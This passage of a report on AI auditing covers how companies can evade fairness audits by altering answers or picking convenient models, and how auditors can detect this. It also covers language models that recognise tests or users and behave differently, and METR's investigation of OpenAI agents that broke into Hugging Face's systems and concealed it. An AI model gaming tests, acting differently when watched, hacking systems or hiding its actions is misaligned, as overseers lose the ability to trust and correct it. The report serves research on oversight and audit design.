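Suppose the true gap is 0.06, the limit is 0.05, and the auditor sends 400 queries, half from each group. Each changed answer can reduce the gap by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changed answers hide the excess of 0.01. If the smaller group had only 40 people, one would be enough.

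An auditor can look for altered answers by including check queries, for which they already know the model's true answer. They might have submitted the same application earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company changes m of its n answers and the auditor has k checks, the chance of catching at least one change is:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that the company can't tell a check from any other query. With 20 perfectly disguised checks, q is 1 and the result is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. By an exact calculation, an auditor who wanted a 95% chance would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 queries, and would then have little need for the company's answers.

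### Hiding the audit in a larger set of queries

Godinot and colleagues propose that the auditor hide which queries it will use. The auditor and the company first agree on more queries than the audit needs, say 2,000. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to those answers. The auditor then chooses 400 at random and collects only those answers, using private information retrieval. For each answer, the auditor sends an encrypted request, which the company's computer combines with every record in the database without being able to read the request. The auditor decrypts the result to get that answer. The company doesn't learn which answers the auditor saw, and it reveals no more of them than in an ordinary audit.

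The extra queries leave the company unsure of passing, though they don't by themselves make cheating easier to detect. With 2,000 candidates, half from each group, the company would need ten changes to reduce the gap from 0.06 to 0.05. That is the same proportion as two in 400, so 20 checks would still have only a 10% chance of catching one. But the gap among the 400 chosen queries will be somewhat above or below the gap among all 2,000, so a company that had only just met the limit would fail about half the time. To be safer, it has to remove more of the gap. Removing all of it would take 60 changes, or 3% of the answers, and 20 perfect checks would catch at least one of them about 46% of the time.

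Godinot and colleagues calculated the chances for three real datasets, assuming that a company wanted to hide half of its gap. These are some of the results for an auditor with 50 checks, each with an 80% chance of being well disguised:

| Dataset and groups compared | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants, by race | 68% | 90% |
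| COMPAS defendants, by gender | 44% | 68% |
| Credit-card customers, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter posts, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on how cautious the company is. In all these comparisons, the imagined company removed essentially the whole gap from the hidden set, but only half of it in the ordinary audit. A company willing to risk failing would change fewer answers and be harder to catch. The protocol barely helped with the Twitter posts because the gap was under 0.01 and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, so the company needed to change very few answers. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by choosing equal numbers from each group.

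The protocol also assumes that the regulator can make the company take part and that the candidates resemble the people the model assesses in practice. If they don't, the company could treat the candidates fairly and everyone else unfairly. The auditor still needs true answers for the checks, which may be hard to get for a hiring tool if rejected applicants never learn their scores. Retrieval was fast, taking about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte database, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte one. Auditors who can see a model's internals can also use probes like those Goyal, Cen and Ho trained to spot substituted answers, though these missed many cases.

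### Choosing a convenient model

None of these checks will catch a company whose answers really come from its model. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individuals, so the company can choose which to use. It may choose well, for instance by adopting the fairest of several equally accurate credit models. But a bank in a dispute with a rejected applicant could look for an accurate model that rejects that applicant and present it as the obvious one to use.

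Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, studied two ways of manipulating a model. "Hard manipulation" means editing a trained model's parameters to change particular decisions. "Soft manipulation" means training many plausible models and keeping the one with the desired result. The table gives their analysis of what an auditor could detect, with each row adding to the evidence in the rows above.

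| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model chosen from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| Black-box tests | Passes | Passes |
| Training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| A pre-registered plan | Caught | Caught |

Black-box tests fail to detect either a model edited after training or one chosen from thousands of candidates, because both answer every query consistently. An auditor with the training data and code can detect the edited model, since rerunning the code produces the unedited version. But rerunning the code for the chosen model produces the same model again and doesn't reveal the others. Pre-registration solves this by making the company file a plan before it starts training, stating which models it will try and how it will choose among them. The auditor can then check that the final model came from that plan.

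This analysis assumes that companies will be vague about what they did but won't lie outright, because lying to a regulator can bring severe penalties. Pre-registration also works only if the company files its plan before seeing any results, which may be hard to confirm when the company has had the data all along.

Chou and colleagues trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four public datasets to measure how much freedom the choice of model gives. They compared these with the model an analyst with no stake in the outcome would have chosen after a normal search. The percentages below are the share of people for whom at least one model of similar accuracy gave the opposite decision.

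| Dataset | What the model predicts | Error within 1% | Error within 1%, plus other checks | Error within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Whether a home-equity borrower will repay | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will be rearrested | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Adult | Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German credit | Whether someone is a good credit risk | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

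The other checks covered the impact ratio, which New York's hiring audits report, and further measures of accuracy. They made the search less effective on every dataset but never stopped it from working. The German dataset's figures are probably high partly because it has only 1,000 people, which makes it hard to tell which of two models is better.

No single model reversed all of these decisions. The company has to know whose decision it wants to change, so the danger is greatest in lawsuits and complaints about one person. Editing a model was more powerful. Chou and colleagues found that, with one exception, they could reverse the decision on any one person in the data used to score the models without changing anyone else's prediction, while keeping the error within 1%.

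The choice of model can also change overall estimates. In a study of California wildfires, the neutral model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme fire growth to climate change. Other models with similar accuracy gave figures between −11% and 48%, and the extra checks narrowed that range to between 1% and 32%. An oil company defending a lawsuit over fire damage would have reason to choose the model with the lowest estimate.

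A proposed remedy called Reconcile uses observed outcomes to correct whichever of two disagreeing models is further off. It settled most disagreements. But on the COMPAS data, when the second model was picked to reverse a neutral model's decision, the reversed decision prevailed for 31% of people, compared with 7.5% when the second model was picked at random. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of choosing the second model deliberately, because a random model often agreed with the neutral one from the start.

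Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in areas such as credit, hiring and criminal justice. All areas required some documentation, and most let a regulator or court ask for tests, data or code. None required pre-registration. Drug regulators already require it for the statistical analysis of clinical trials, and it would take little work for a single analysis prepared for a court case. It suits a commercial model less well, because the company keeps updating the model and may change its purpose. Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions of such models, so that when someone challenges a decision, the version that made it can be examined. Their experiments used tables of data, and it is unclear how far the results apply to language models.

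### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

A company can also pass an audit with one model and give its customers another, whether or not it means to. Godinot and colleagues mention that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarization on the platform.

The simplest check is to send the same queries through the audit interface and through ordinary customer accounts. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input and all 300 answers match, the two versions probably disagree on no more than 1% of similar queries, by the rule of three. A chatbot's wording varies between attempts, so the auditor has to compare how often it refuses or makes a certain mistake. This method needs only black-box access and tests the whole product, including filters. A mismatch means the audit result may no longer apply, but it doesn't prove deception, because the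 company may have updated a filter or changed a setting. The auditor also has to repeat the check after the audit ends.

An auditor with more access can take a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the file of weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code. The auditor records the fingerprint during the audit and later compares it with the fingerprint of the file on the company's servers. This takes little effort, but someone must still establish that the company uses that file to answer customers' questions.

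Cryptography could provide that link. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A company could commit to a model that an auditor has examined, then attach to each answer a proof that this model produced it, while keeping the weights secret. Researchers have designed related proofs for narrower claims, for example that a company trained a simple type of model fairly, or that a model treats groups fairly on the data it receives in use.

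Secure hardware can also let an outsider check which model is running. Some processors have a protected area that runs a program and signs a statement identifying it. This is usually much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

| Method | What it can certify | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Two files are identical | Which file answers customers | Access to the company's servers |
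| Zero-knowledge proof | The model the company committed to gave this answer | Anything about the model that the proof doesn't cover | Potentially heavy computing; the company must run the protocol |
| Secure hardware | A particular program ran on a genuine chip | Whether the program is fair or safe | Suitable chips; trust in their maker |
| Proof of training | The stated data and code could have produced the model | How many other models the company tried | Detailed records of the training |
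| Encrypted queries | The company's computer answered without reading the question | Whether customers get the same model, unless the company also proves it | Heavy computing; often changes to the model |

Encrypted queries would prevent a company from tailoring its answers, with no need to agree on a set of candidates first. But a neural network would have to do encrypted arithmetic in every layer for each query, while private information retrieval needs only one step with little computation. Godinot and colleagues therefore consider their protocol a practical compromise. For large language models, checks that need less computation are likely to remain the realistic option for some time.

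All of these methods verify a calculation. A fairness rule can be written as a calculation, but safety can't yet be. Even if a company proved that its customers use the same chatbot that was audited, the audit could still have missed a dangerous ability.

### When the model recognizes a test

A perfect match between the two models also doesn't help if the same weights behave differently in a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were each better at this than the same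 company's older models. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test when asked if they are in one. They did not measure whether models consider this unprompted or act on it, and the evidence on that is mixed. A model might behave better than usual because it is being tested, or worse because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. An auditor can't correct for this by discounting every good result, because the error could go in either direction.

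In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what most people worry about. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. The problem may therefore come more from models trying to work out what the tester wants than from their recognizing tests.

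*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when a line at the start told it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, despite an apparent contradiction, because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The experiment used one environment and took a few days, and its author calls the result very tentative.

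Anthropic has looked for evaluation awareness inside its models. In its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored what they found. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this appeared to shape a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without this information readers know that the audit results are less reliable but not how to adjust for it.

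According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge how well aligned a frontier model was, because the model so often stated that it was being tested. The evaluator was probably right to decline, but a model that doesn't mention tests may still be aware of them.

### When the model recognizes the user

Models can also behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues from the non-profit lab Transluce, tested Claude models on the same tasks under 280 user identities. These included well-known AI researchers and executives, unknown people at the same organizations, celebrities from other fields and members of the general public. With the well-known AI figures, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act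 as they had said. They also marked other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10, but refused borderline requests about as often as they did for anyone else.

Those averages are small, but some individuals produced much larger changes, including in how suspicious the models were of borderline requests. The researchers then tested one well-known figure on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence than they did with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. The effect seems unintended, and Zhong and colleagues believe it is a by-product of training.

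In the main experiment, the models mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of their written reasoning and the possibility of a test in only 1.5%. The latest Claude and GPT models hardly ever mentioned either, though their behaviour still changed. An auditor who reads a model's reasoning to detect such awareness would therefore miss most of it.

The study mainly measured what models predicted about themselves and how they graded answers, and it describes the changes as relatively benign so far. Auditors still have reason not to run every test from an account in their firm's name, or to rely only on invented people and companies. They can repeat part of a test with a range of realistic users and report any differences. They can also vary what they tell the model about the test's purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the results vary widely, auditors should not present any one of them as the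 model's normal behaviour.

### The dispute over sampling real use

A more direct solution would be to look at what the model does when nobody is testing it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors can't trust test environments alone and should sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study of user identities, isn't convinced that having people evaluate random conversations would be enough, because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

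Steinhardt is right that sampling can't replace tests. A company has to decide whether a new model is safe before releasing it, when the model has no real users. Sampling also easily misses rare dangers. Most users never ask for help with a weapon, so their conversations reveal little about whether the model could provide it.

But sampling can show whether the tests are any good. Hsu and Arnesen needed data from real use to discover that their safety tests were misleading, and OpenAI is beginning to track the difference between tests and real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing, and acknowledges that each has shortcomings. An auditor could compare test results with real use after a release and use the findings to improve the tests for the next model. The auditor would need the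 company's records of real conversations. Because those records contain users' private information, the audit contract would have to specify who may read them, how the company selects the sample, and how the auditor can check that nobody has removed the worst examples.

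## Who pays, chooses and checks the auditor

The company under audit usually negotiates that contract. It often chooses and pays the auditor, and it decides whether to invite them back. An auditor who depends on a company this way has reasons to look less hard or to soften their findings. AI companies have only recently begun to give outsiders access, so some of the best evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from pollution auditors in India. Their reports became far more accurate under a system in which factories no longer chose or paid them.

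### The parts of independence

Laws often treat independence mainly as a matter of money. New York's hiring law and the Illinois audit law both bar auditors from having a financial interest in the company. An auditor can meet that condition and still depend on the company in other ways, so it is more useful to ask five separate questions:

- Who selects the auditor? A company with a free choice can look for a lenient one.
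- Who pays? An auditor who lives on the company's fees can lose them by being too critical.
- Who sets the scope? An honest answer to a narrow question can leave out the worst problem.
- Who may redact the report? Readers can't judge evidence that the company has removed.
- Does the auditor need the company's permission to come back? If so, even an unpaid auditor has something to lose.

An auditor can do well on some of these questions and poorly on others. A journalist who tests a chatbot from an ordinary account is independent in nearly every way but sees very little. FTI had enough freedom to criticize X's handling of systemic risk in its first platform audit, but X could choose its auditor and hired a different firm the next year.

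### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis ran to 91 pages. The published version, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the work in unusual detail, so the five questions can be taken in turn.

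OpenAI selected the investigators. The team was two METR employees and one Redwood researcher working under contract to METR.

The assessors took no fee, which is METR's standard policy for such assessments. But they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000, to analyse the agents' records. Although this was not income, they could not have finished in the time available without it, and OpenAI controlled the supply. At their request, OpenAI raised the limit on how much text they could process per minute, eventually to ten times the original.

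OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team read were from 7 July or later. By OpenAI's own account, its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and continued to break into its infrastructure after 13 July, but neither was in scope. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to the misbehaviour. Six resembled questions that METR had just proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the one about the test, which is sensible, though a "yes" would shift some of the blame onto the test.

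The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes were any good. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had recently set out what a full investigation would need, which can be compared with what the team got.

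| METR's requirements for a full investigation | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, over three visits |
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with a small share of the activity missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
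| Searches of the training data | Training was out of scope |

METR had also acknowledged that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and this investigation fits that description. The team couldn't use the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased some of the rest of the more than 100 in their private report to the company. OpenAI also removed some background on how the main model was trained and used. It commented on emphasis and tone, and the team made some changes in response. For its May 2026 report on four companies, METR had similarly let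 each company approve the disclosure of non-public evidence but gave it no editorial control.

The investigators obtained one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators about this, but that is better than having to trust OpenAI.

### Reading the records with OpenAI's own model

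The transcripts were too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of words or nearly that. The three delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one resulting summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive.

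The team checked what it could by hand but often had to rely on the AI's account, and METR acknowledges it isn't confident it would have noticed if the model had lied. Relying on the AI also made the investigation less independent, because the investigators were using OpenAI's product to judge OpenAI's products. A model from another developer might have missed different things. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send its transcripts to a competitor, but the team could in principle have run a model with public weights on OpenAI's computers.

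The investigators did better at checking whether they had the right records. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI added nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates. It found these with a much simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor sampling a chatbot's real conversations could use the same check. The check would miss anything absent from both the transcripts and the message board records, and OpenAI had supplied both.

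### The investigators' defence and their critics

In a footnote to the report, the investigators write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also point out that OpenAI answered their questions openly, shared transcripts it described as unredacted and twice invited them back to fill gaps. They regard the exercise as an excellent precedent.

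Some readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong were less sure. One argued that the team was far too small and its questions far too narrow. Another wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. This reader praised the investigators but blamed the terms they worked under, and wanted them to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American plane crash, required by law if companies won't offer it. A third thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they saw what they weren't getting. Other readers replied that the report was still much better than having only OpenAI's version.

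The critics are right about the terms. OpenAI had the final say on selection, scope and redaction, and the footnote shows that the prospect of future access also influenced the investigators. But nobody in the discussion identified a conclusion that either of these had distorted, and withdrawing would have left the public with OpenAI's own report, which METR hadn't seen before publication and had no mandate to check. The proposal for a law is more convincing than the call to withdraw, because investigators with a legal right of access wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

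### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more lasting arrangement, in which outsiders would have permanent access to the company's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He wants every frontier developer to adopt it. These "embedded" evaluators would have roughly an employee's access, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. They could publish their findings. According to Krywko, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

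The main argument for embedding evaluators is that outsiders usually see a model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the risk also depends on things that no test of the model will reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers all its agents. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator. But its example is a good one, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the incident, so a pre-release test might never have included it.

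On 18 September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had also started and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks. Any of these organizations could presumably serve as the external auditor or evaluator that the White House accord calls for.

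Anthropic still decides which outsiders can test its models. Three days before Amodei's essay, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

### Capture and redaction

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician and auditor, thinks Amodei's plan is naive. He told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and join the staff for drinks on Friday will find it hard to criticize people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. It is hard to follow both pieces of advice. A company could rotate its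 evaluators, or have colleagues who never work on site write the final conclusions, but either would lose some of the understanding that embedding is meant to provide.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. He also considers METR too small for the job and says it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the comparison is weak on this point because a bank can't remove its government supervisors.

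There is some evidence against the simplest version of this criticism. METR published its critical review of Anthropic's Risk Report in May, and five months later Anthropic gave METR desks. A company looking for an evaluator that wouldn't criticize it would probably have chosen someone else. But METR was still a visitor when it wrote that review, and one published disagreement can't show how many smaller ones its staff might not raise.

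Accenture raises a different problem because it is also Anthropic's customer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In ISO's terms, a customer that audits its supplier is a second party, not a third. Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but its use of Claude is harder to dismiss. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could embarrass it in front of its clients.

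Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither exists yet.

Some redaction is justified, since nobody should publish a method for getting past a model's safeguards against weapons, so Chiodo goes too far in saying that a company which reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards's worry that commercial and political motives will decide what gets published seems better founded. The word "proprietary" is a problem because it could describe almost anything an evaluator learns inside a company. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting evaluators state publicly whether a redaction affects their conclusions, as METR did at OpenAI, and by giving someone outside the company the final decision when the company and an evaluator disagree.

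### The trial in Gujarat

Both disputes are partly about how auditors would act under different terms, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can provide a comparison group. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) includes one. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

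The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify them for false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Auditors often charged less than it would have cost to take and analyse the samples, which suggests that some weren't taking them.

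The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Typical fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
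| Re-checks | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

For the re-checks, staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

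Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges re-check some plants that were under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings were just below it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, which would bring the rate down to about 6%. Plants under the new rules also polluted less.

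Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The difference persisted when the researchers compared each firm's audits under one set of rules with its audits under the other. The same firm was more honest about a factory that couldn't fire it than about one that could, which suggests that the terms of the work caused the difference, not the auditors' character.

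The plants under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also explain why the changes probably depend on each other. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor, and with re-checks alone, auditors who want to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient.

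### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its audit law, and a legislature could use a similar fee to pay the auditors. The fee would have to cover computing, or auditors would keep relying on free credits from the companies they examine. At $400,000 for six days, computing could be a large part of the bill.

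Random assignment requires enough auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more wanted to join than the researchers could use. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and those that can tend to specialize. A regulator could instead choose the auditor itself, which would still take the decision away from the company. Random assignment would work better for hiring tools, since many more firms can calculate an impact ratio than can test a model for dangerous knowledge of virology.

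Re-checks are also easiest for hiring tools. Anyone with the same applicant records should get the same ratios, and the state's recheck of New York City's reviews found many potential violations that the city had missed. For a frontier model, a second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. Suppose the auditor of Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, runs 200 tests and misreports ten of the results. If another team repeats 40 tests chosen at random, it has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. Larkfield would have to keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested. Because a model's answers vary, the second team should also re-score the saved answers before alleging misreporting.

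This wouldn't work for the judgements that matter most. A chimney's sulphur dioxide emissions are measurable, but two competent reviewers can honestly disagree about whether a developer has made a strong argument that its model is safe. It would be hard to tell a reviewer who had softened a conclusion to keep a client from one who had found the argument convincing.

The value of more accurate reports also depends on whether the regulator acts on them. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity, and it often punished violations when it had evidence.

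### How far the comparison with accountants goes

Accountancy is the obvious model for a permanent system of AI audits, but it has several advantages that AI auditing lacks. One is a set of accepted standards, which Anthropic acknowledges do not yet exist for embedded evaluators. Another is that accountants examine the books for a year that has ended, so the transactions don't change during the audit, whereas an AI developer may update its model several times before the auditor finishes the report.

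An accountant who carelessly signs off false accounts may face lawsuits and penalties. A case against an AI auditor would be much harder to win, because there is no accepted standard for what a careful auditor would have done. Full liability might also drive out the non-profits that now do much of this work, since one large judgment could bankrupt them. They could carry insurance, but insurers would have little basis for setting a price.

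A developer's legal liability also affects which auditor it has reason to choose. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework proposes that compliance with a federal regime should not by itself protect a company from being sued under state law (Anthropic, 2026). If a clean report gave a developer immunity, it would have every reason to hire the auditor most willing to write one. A developer that stays liable for what its model does gains more from an auditor who finds the fault before anyone else does.

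Accountants who audit listed companies also have an overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It decides who can audit these companies, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. An equivalent for AI could inspect a sample of audits each year and publish what it found, which would make re-checks like Gujarat's permanent.

Copying accountancy in full would also copy its main weakness, which is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. Decades of professional standards have evidently not removed this problem. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. They also cite research on credit rating agencies, which are often paid by the companies they rate. One study compared such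 an agency with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Licensing auditors and finding enough of them

Anthropic has proposed limiting companies' choice of auditor more than accountancy does. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's framework would require the largest developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them within six months of the rules taking effect. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient one. The accounting board does not assign auditors to companies. Three months after making the proposal, Anthropic decided to select and pay Accenture itself, which is somewhat inconsistent with the proposal, though no assignment system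 existed for it to use.

The framework mentions licensing for evaluators, and California is setting up a register of AI auditors. Licences can keep out incompetent auditors but would do little about auditors' dependence on the companies that pay them. In the Gujarat trial, every auditor was already certified, including those who filed false reports. A rating would be more useful if it were based on re-checks of auditors' work than on qualifications or client satisfaction, since a client may be most satisfied with an auditor who found nothing.

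Strict licensing could also make a shortage of auditors worse. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because nobody can properly audit work they don't understand. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI, and METR has six at Anthropic. Under the White House accord, six companies are supposed to engage outside auditors by the end of December 2026. These companies are competing with the auditors to hire people who understand frontier models.

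Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. Money could help fairly soon, and the $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest would train many people. But much of the new profession would then learn the job at Accenture, which Anthropic chose and pays, and which is one of Anthropic's biggest customers. A public fund could train evaluators without such ties, and a system that assigns auditors to developers would need these evaluators before it could offer an alternative.

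## How firms respond to audits

Most auditors can only recommend changes, regardless of who pays them. The company decides what to do about the findings, and it often starts responding before the audit begins. Companies respond in five main ways and may combine several.

| Response | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the system | Changes or withdraws the product so that the fault goes away | Three companies improved their face-analysis software after a public audit |
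| Building internal controls | Gives its own staff the job of finding faults, and the power to act on them | OpenAI made models pass an alignment test before wider use inside the company |
| Complying on paper | Produces the right documents while practice stays the same | Equifax had security policies but left a known weakness unpatched |
| Narrowing scope or access | Limits what the auditor can examine or publish | OpenAI agreed seven questions with METR and could redact the answers |
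| Shaping the rules | Tries to influence which audits the law requires | Frontier developers have proposed federal audit laws |

### Fixing the system

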